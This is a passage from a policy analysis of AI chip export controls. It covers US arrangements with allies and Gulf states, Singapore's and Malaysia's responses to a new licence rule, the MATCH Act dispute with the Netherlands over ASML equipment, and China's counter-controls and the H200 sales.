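A cloud company with universal status and a million controlled chips could have placed up to 250,000 of them outside the favoured group of close allies, but no more than 70,000 in any one outside country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the whole allowance. Most of its capacity would have stayed within the group, and no single outside government could have gained much control over it. Companies with universal status and those with national status both had to meet security conditions and report to BIS.

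Countries excluded from the rule's top tier objected to their lower status as much as to the caps on chip purchases. In ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, a European Commission spokesperson argued that EU members were no security risk and should be able to buy without limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on American AI. Chipmakers warned that some countries would turn to China. According to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS accepted much of this criticism when it dropped the rule, citing the burden on industry and the diplomatic harm of giving partners "second-tier" status. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of whether the caps would have held or whether the excluded countries would have bought Chinese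 chips.

### Deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Exports of American chips to the Gulf remained restricted after the United States decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Older controls still required a licence for most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* pointed out, and the Trump administration negotiated with one government at a time.

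In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the chips from being diverted. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, an economic condition that has little to do with where the chips end up.

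In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed two companies, G42 and the Saudi state-owned Humain, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 54,000 TPP a chip, each company's allowance is 1.89 billion TPP. This is more than twice the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for an entire country, although the rule would have let a company with national validated status buy more. A wealthy government can do well out of such a negotiation, but other governments learn little from it about what they would have to offer, and a poor country cannot promise to finance data centres in America.

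### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's more general alternative is a sales programme. An executive order directed the Commerce Department to promote complete American AI systems abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from US adversaries. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each participating consortium to offer five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, AI models, security and applications. The lead company must be American, with no foreign parent. American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the AI model.

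No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner can come from a "country of concern" such as China, and a consortium cannot build its package on openly published Chinese models. A foreign company can supply the largest share of the hardware, or the AI model, only in exceptional cases and only in a package for its own country. This exception lets a partner country include its own AI developer, but that developer cannot use the programme to sell its models to third countries.

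Consortia had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed in June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the Commerce Department, which now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, chose the first 33 consortia. They are led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. US commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the chosen consortia get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second route opened on 30 November for single deals that do not need all five layers.

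Unlike validated end user status, which involves vetting buyers, the programme involves vetting sellers. A consortium can join before it has a customer, and joining does not guarantee a licence. BIS must still assess the buyer when it receives an application, so a ministry in Jakarta that chooses one of the programme's packages may get a quicker decision, but BIS can still refuse the licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The call for proposals partly does this by favouring markets where American support could sway a buyer who is also considering Chinese technology, though the department can still choose packages for any other market.

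### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA (2026). On 15 November 2026, those six, together with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

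The declaration, which Tulsa Today published in full, defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and calls their protection "a shared endeavor". It reaffirms cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own law. The State Department proposed five working groups: policy frameworks; AI adoption; supply chains; "safe harbors" and security hubs; and AI security. The declaration contains no licence exemption, chip allocation or procedure for withdrawing access. Exporters still generally need a US licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Qatar or the UAE, though that could change if a working group later gives "safe harbor" a legal meaning.

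China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### Who can withdraw access

| Arrangement | Who is trusted | Cap on volume | What the recipient must do | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member states, with no right to buy | None | Control listed goods and exchange information | Each exporting government |
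| Implemented Export Controls | Countries with equivalent controls | None | Keep those controls in force | BIS |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | 18 partners and vetted companies | By country and by company | Meet security conditions and report | BIS |
| UAE and Saudi deals | Named companies, backed by government promises | Set for each company | Meet security conditions and report | Commerce Department |
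| American AI Exports Program | Sellers led by American companies | None | Meet the terms of any licence | BIS, through the licence |
| Pax Silica | Participating states, with no licensing benefit | None | Cooperate on enforcement | No provision |

The US government alone can withdraw the access that American arrangements grant, even from a close ally's companies. In August 2025 BIS gave 120 days' notice that it would end the validated end-user status under which Samsung and SK Hynix brought American equipment into their factories in China. Both companies are from South Korea, one of the Diffusion Rule's 18 partners. BIS later gave them annual licences, which let production continue but required them to seek approval each year.

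### Singapore

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. BIS dated its press release about the remote-access rule the same day and filed the rule's text for public inspection a day later, when most news outlets reported it. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries that already needed a licence for advanced chips at roughly 40. Singapore thus joined them within about a day of declaring itself an aligned partner.

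The immediate background was the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Press reports put the value of the shipments at more than $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Singapore did not contest Washington's right to make the rule, and its ministries said they were studying it and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it acts against companies that break its own laws, for example by making false customs declarations, and can help American officials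 carry out checks on its territory. It had already done so in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed.

Wong also distinguished chips used in Singapore from those only sold through it, which the sales figures combine. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but that companies there used only about 1% of the chips. Sellers booked the rest through Singapore and shipped them directly to other countries. Wong said that the government knew exactly how the chips in Singapore's data centres were deployed, and that it could manage some loss of the transit trade. An inspection in Singapore can confirm how the chips there are deployed, but it can't check a server that a Singapore company bought and shipped directly to Jakarta.

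The two governments need each other's records for that, but sharing has gone badly. Digital Development Minister Josephine Teo said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that Singapore opened its own Megaspeed investigation in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested in the company. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, according to Chen in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*. Teo added that Singapore had received very little help from Supermicro, the American maker of the servers. Wong later said that Washington had not provided all the information Singapore asked for.

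Talks moved quickly after the announcement. On 17 November, Teo and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for trusted access. On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The next day, Wong said the two governments were working on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore was also reviewing its regulations and monitoring.

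By 1 December the tone in Washington had changed. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said he wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy companies would keep their access. But the licence requirement remained in force. Helberg's department does not issue the licences, and neither government had published criteria for a trusted data centre. Nvidia's server partners had warned buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries of delays, according to a Financial Times story cited in Report's *Сингапур ведет переговоры с США о сохранении доступа к передовым чипам* (2026). Gan said his government had not confirmed any halt in deliveries.

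Chen, a researcher at Singapore's S Rajaratnam School of International Studies, concludes that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even when this harms its partners. He advises Singapore to propose joint work, such as mapping Megaspeed's network, before Washington asks for it. Singapore's early cooperation seems to have improved its standing, but it has not yet gained an exemption.

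### Malaysia

Malaysia has more to lose, because it has built the most data centre capacity in the region. It approved data centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In CIMB Bank's worst case, cited in the same report, the restrictions would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that the disruption lasts six months and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed, so the national effect would probably be modest even if some developers suffer badly.

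Malaysia's government promised to comply with the US restrictions on AI chips. It sought clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it received the official requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). It also pledged to tell operators not to host or serve companies on the US blacklist. This goes further than Singapore's position, since Malaysia would be asking its own companies to enforce that blacklist.

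Compliance depends on information that Malaysia does not have. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, when he asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia has had a Strategic Trade Act since 2010 and added rules for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2026, but neither required data centres to disclose their customers. Johari plans a legal duty to declare chips subject to US export controls. However, the government does not expect to bring its data centre bill to Parliament until 2027, and operators with existing rentals need their US licences by mid-February 2027.

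Operators may not know the answers either. An analyst at MBSB Research noted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that many operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and some provide only the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Such an operator can promise not to serve restricted companies but would struggle to prove that it had kept that promise.

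### Company-level trust and caps compared

Approving companies in advance is faster than licensing each shipment. It also makes responsibility clear, because one company signs the conditions, reports to BIS and loses its approval if it breaks the conditions. The November rule's exemption for companies with an American parent is cruder, because it applies regardless of a company's record.

Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay. He told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the US export rule also affects anyone who wants to own chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects, while customers of American cloud services will notice it less. Southeast Asian companies can therefore keep using AI, but American firms may supply more of it.

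The security argument for preferring American companies is that US authorities can demand records from a US parent and punish it at home, which they cannot easily do to a Malaysian operator. But this shows only that American companies are easier to police, and a local company cannot earn the exemption through good conduct. The Diffusion Rule was fairer in this respect because a vetted company from Malaysia or Brazil could have applied for national status.

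Caps, by contrast, require no judgement about anyone's honesty and limit the damage when checks fail. If the reports about Megaspeed are right and its chips cost about $40,000 each, $7.5 billion would have bought nearly 190,000, almost four times the Diffusion Rule's standard allowance for one country. A cap might have exposed shipments on that scale early, although a network with subsidiaries in several countries could have spread its orders among them.

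Chip caps burden honest buyers. The standard cap was the same for India as for Luxembourg, and a government planning a large national data centre would have needed validated status or a security agreement with Washington. Yet with a published cap, lenders at least know how many chips a project can count on, whereas under case-by-case review nobody knows until BIS decides. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that banks had already put about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres on hold before the November rule appeared.

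## The dispute over controls on chipmaking equipment

The United States can act largely alone on AI chips because American companies design most of them. It has less power over the machines that make chips, because Dutch and Japanese companies build several kinds that an advanced factory needs. American officials have spent years persuading both governments to adopt controls like their own. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would set a deadline for the two governments to do so. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to Dutch and Japanese machines.

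### Who makes the machines

A lithography machine shines light at a patterned plate and focuses the image on a silicon wafer, printing a chip's circuits one layer at a time. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a shorter wavelength than deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, so EUV machines can print finer patterns and make more advanced chips than DUV machines can.

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also dominates the market for the best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Its established rival in that market is Nikon of Japan. China's biggest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines and uses DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not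 all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

American companies are strong in other steps of chipmaking. Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch thin layers, and KLA makes inspection equipment. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Applied Materials and Lam, so Japan could undo an American ban on etching machines by letting Tokyo Electron take the orders. The Netherlands can complete an American ban by blocking sales of lithography machines, because a factory cannot print circuits without them.

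### When a rival fills the gap

Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy 100 etching machines a year, 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese one. The United States then bans the American sales. The effect on China depends on how many extra machines the Japanese company can deliver:

Fall in supply = share of the supplier that stops × (1 − fraction of the gap that rivals fill)

If the Japanese company cannot expand, China's supply falls by 60%. If the company replaces half of the missing machines, supply falls by 30%, and if it replaces nine-tenths, by only 6%. The American company loses 60 sales in every case, so the cost to the United States stays the same while the effect on China shrinks. The more machines the Japanese company replaces, the more money it earns for research.

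If Japan joins the ban, only Chinese toolmakers can fill the gap. Their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the broker Bernstein estimates in Hindustan Times. The Senate version of the MATCH Act takes Chinese supply into account. Except for equipment it lists by name, the bill covers a machine only if, at enactment, China and other "countries of concern" could not make enough comparable ones to meet 75% of their own demand. If Chinese companies could already supply 75 of every 100 etching machines that China needs, even a complete allied ban would remove at most 25.

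### Alignment by negotiation

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that opposes the bill, Washington could not block the sale of one machine to a Chinese customer because the machine contained too little American content. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse.

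In October 2022 the United States restricted a much wider range of equipment on its own, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, without naming China. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's most advanced immersion lithography machines.

American rules still reached further. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if they contained only a trace of American content. The claim applied only if the exporting country did not control the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own controls, which gave the United States a partner willing to enforce the restriction. ASML told shareholders that it would now apply for export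 licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

The negotiations gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, Hindustan Times reports, and by one estimate Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so not all of the increase was a rush to beat the controls. But IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion.

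In December 2024 the United States announced restrictions on 140 more companies, and Fortune (2024) expected the Netherlands to follow. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, so both governments still controlled their own companies' sales.

The biggest remaining difference is over maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Maintenance matters because a sales ban does not affect machines that China already owns. According to IO+, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months of losing ASML's maintenance.

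### What the MATCH Act would do

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Both would direct the Commerce and State Departments to list the equipment and Chinese factories that need controls, and to start negotiating with supplier countries immediately.

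| | Senate bill as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment covered | All immersion machines, plus other equipment | "Key chokepoint" equipment that officials identify |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after enactment | 240 days after enactment |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| US control follows if | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security | Officials cannot certify that all supplier countries have aligned |
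| Servicing of listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None stated | After five years |

The House deadline is longer, but officials would have less freedom once it expired. Under the Senate bill, before imposing controls they must certify, country by country, that they have exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would "materially undermine" American security. An administration that wanted to keep talking could hesitate to make that finding. Under the House bill, American controls apply to any supplier country that has not aligned its own, unless officials can certify that all supplier countries have done so. Both bills allow an extension only if an ally is taking concrete steps towards equivalent controls.

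If negotiation fails, Commerce would have to control the ally's equipment directly, restrict the American components inside it, or both. The bills cover foreign-made items with any controlled American content, whereas the usual threshold is 25%, and items containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment. Almost every modern lithography machine would meet that definition. The House text would also have BIS write to the heads of foreign toolmakers to set out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

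An ally could avoid or end American control by adopting rules with "the same practical effect". This resembles the September 2024 arrangement, in which the Dutch took over licensing by adopting the control themselves, except that allies would face a deadline and Washington would judge whether their rules were equivalent. Commerce would have to restore American control within 60 days of a finding that an ally had later weakened its rules.

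The Senate bill defines servicing as almost any help with a machine, in person or remote, including installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and even maintenance advice. The bill's countrywide controls exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate. This exemption would help South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, whose factories there already depend on annual US licences.

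### ASML's exposure

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). In July, ASML (2026) said it expected China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026, on total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, which implies sales to China of roughly €9 billion.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, almost all of ASML's Chinese business. Bank of America's estimate is lower. Its analysts, cited in AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, calculated that a full ban on immersion machines and services for China could cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15% and its operating profit by 16% to 17%. They assumed that China made up about 29% of sales, so the ban would remove about half of ASML's Chinese revenue. ASML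 expects a smaller share for 2026, and losing half of that would cut revenue by closer to 10%, or about €4.5 billion.

The bank's figures also do not account for sales ASML could make elsewhere instead. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027 because demand is strong, and other customers would probably buy some of the machines that China could not. Income from servicing machines in China would be much harder to replace.

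### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that uneven controls damage American companies without stopping China. Senate Democrats describe the aim as uniform rules for American and allied suppliers. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, says the bill would close loopholes and keep the next decade's growth in chip manufacturing and jobs in the United States and allied countries. Security and commercial interests align here because an American company gains when its foreign competitors face the same ban.

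The numerical example supports the sponsors' argument where American and Japanese companies sell similar machines. It offers less support for controls on lithography, where no American company is losing orders to ASML. The argument for those controls is that ASML's machines and engineers help Chinese factories make AI chips that US controls are meant to deny China.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replied in October that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. He accepted that limits on immersion technology might slow China but said they would not stop it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Dassen has a commercial interest, but some evidence supports his view. In July The Information reported that a Chinese company had begun to make an immersion machine. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry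 group, expects China's lithography industry to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030 (Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Analysts have questioned whether China can produce such machines in large numbers.

A pseudonymous lithography specialist warned in Hindustan Times that if servicing were banned, ASML's machines in China would probably pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Limits on sales would also affect cars and consumer electronics, which use 28-nanometre chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips and could not expand production without new DUV machines.

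Supporters can answer that China is already trying to replace foreign machines and will continue whatever Congress does. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the years China loses without ASML's machines and support are worth more than the years it gains by investing faster in its own. Neither side has published a calculation that settles this.

### The sovereignty objection

The Dutch government mainly objects to losing control over decisions about ASML's exports. It has restricted the company's sales several times, often under American pressure, but wants to judge exports case by case under Dutch law. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "We will not simply be told what to do" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said that if Congress passed the bill, the Netherlands would ask the US administration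 not to enforce it. BIS declined to enforce its own AI Diffusion Rule, but a statute with deadlines would leave officials less discretion.

Sjoerdsma has sought support from other European governments. Ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Amuse on X reports that the European Union has since joined the Dutch in objecting. The Dutch government argues that export controls work best through voluntary cooperation. Critics fear that ultimatums will undermine forums such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to IO+.

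The sponsors respond in the Senate text that a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, is the "most sustainable path to alignment". An ally would write its own law and could choose its own method, but it could not choose a weaker result, even if it assessed the risk differently. The House text expressly bars officials from using the extension to accept weaker allied rules.

The strength of the objection also depends on what Washington regulates. ASML makes its DUV light sources in San Diego, so the United States has an ordinary territorial claim to control their export. Its claim is much weaker when a Dutch engineer repairs a Dutch machine in Shanghai. ASML could also face legal risks in China if it complied with the American ban.

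Some opponents in the United States object for a different reason. Amuse on X argues that a fixed test would stop the President from accepting partial alignment in exchange for something else he wanted. The bill's supporters consider that restriction useful because it would also stop a future President from trading the controls away.

European critics also accuse Washington of a double standard, because it asks ASML to give up sales while Nvidia still sells some AI chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill in Congress, would partly address this criticism by blocking sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both bills pass, American chip designers and European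 toolmakers will each lose sales.

### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, after the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed. As of 5 December they had not released the final text, and the White House could still lobby for changes. Both chambers must pass the bill and the President must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance of becoming law.

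Eastland's sources say that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so that toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not be banned from doing so. How much this helps toolmakers depends on how officials would judge applications. The House committee text also required only a licence, but officials would have had to certify every year that they reviewed servicing applications under a presumption of denial.

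The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Trump signed it on 31 December, the Senate version would give the Netherlands and Japan until 30 May 2027 to align, or 28 August with the full extension. Under the House version they would have until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension.

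## China's counter-controls and the US–China bargaining over chips

China is the main target of American chip controls, but it also supplies materials that American industry needs. It has adopted its own export controls, some modelled on US rules, and laws that punish companies for complying with foreign restrictions. It also limits how many American AI chips its companies may import.

### Mineral licences

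Since August 2023, China has required licences to export gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips and infrared optics. It later added antimony, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). The US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of primary gallium and 36% of mined antimony worldwide in 2025, as cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

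In December 2024, after Washington widened its chip controls, China's Ministry of Commerce issued a notice aimed only at the United States. One clause banned exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. Another created a presumption that exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer would be denied, and ordered stricter checks on graphite.

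In April 2025 the ministry began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, electronics and weapons. Shortages then threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). China had not banned the exports, but a licence requirement can interrupt supply by itself if officials are slow to approve applications.

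### The October 2025 rules

Until October 2025, China had mostly controlled goods leaving its own territory. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), issued on 9 October, required foreign companies to get the ministry's permission to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another. The notice covered rare-earth magnets, parts containing them, and the metal targets chipmakers use to deposit thin films. A foreign-made item on the list needed a permit if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value.

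Suppose a German company sells an American customer a €1,000 component that contains a listed magnet. The sale would require a Chinese permit if the component contained even €1 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual US threshold, American law would apply only if the American content exceeded €250. China's threshold is closer to the strictest US claims of jurisdiction, such as the claim over older ASML machines with only a trace of American content.

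| Technique | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | Usually above 25% of value, with no minimum for some chipmaking machines | 0.1% of value or more, for listed rare-earth goods |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Listed goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Affiliates rule, at 50% ownership | Presumption of denial, at 50% ownership |
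| Advanced chips and AI | Licence depends on the chip, destination, buyer and use | Case-by-case review of materials for 14-nanometre or finer logic chips, advanced memory, and AI with potential military uses |

The ministry justified the measures by saying that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). Its spokesman also presented them as a response to the US affiliates rule, issued ten days earlier, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). The Mondaq article objects that the measures covered many commercial goods regardless of their relevance to security. The notice did distinguish between uses, however, with a presumption of denial for military users and purposes. An ordinary carmaker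 would have needed a permit, which officials were free to grant.

Most of the notice has never taken effect. Its provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended all of it on 7 November, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The April licence requirement stayed in force.

### The H20 and the H200

Chip licences became bargaining terms in the case of the H20, a processor with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400 that Nvidia designed to comply with the US export limits of October 2023. The US government nevertheless required a licence for it in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. Nvidia and its rival AMD later agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Meanwhile, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks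 in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip posed such risks.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's. The next month BIS moved these sales to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

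- Sales could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Buyers had to screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and those imported on the way to China faced a 25% tariff.

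Nvidia's chips are made mainly in Taiwan and would not normally pass through the United States on the way to China. The testing condition requires them to enter the country, which lets customs collect a tariff of 25% of their value. The result resembles the earlier revenue share, but it is a tax on imports, which the US Constitution allows, unlike a tax on exports.

These terms raise money and protect American buyers, but they do less to establish who ends up with the chips. The Commerce Department approved a buyer called New Matrix whose listed address near Beijing was an empty building, according to a New York Times investigation described in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm that had been on a US restricted list.

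Beijing's restrictions then limited H200 imports more than Washington's did. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy some if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Buyers also had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, up to about 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs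 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. CNA's prices imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year earlier, at which price $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources' count is too high.

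On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It gave no reason.

### From Busan to Shenzhen

The Busan truce rested partly on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The two governments also lowered tariffs and suspended fees on each other's ships. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed to extend the truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules to the same date.

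Each government accuses the other of breaking the bargain. On 6 November Bessent demanded that China deliver the rare earths it had promised. One think tank found that China's rare-earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75% in the year after Busan, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026). Ten days after Bessent's demand, Washington announced the remote-access rule. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule was contrary to the leaders' understandings and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

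Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the announcement. According to NDTV, China described the talks as "positive and constructive", and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Neither government announced any change to the chip rule. The first reports also gave no start date for the tariff cuts the two governments had already negotiated on $30 billion of each other's goods.

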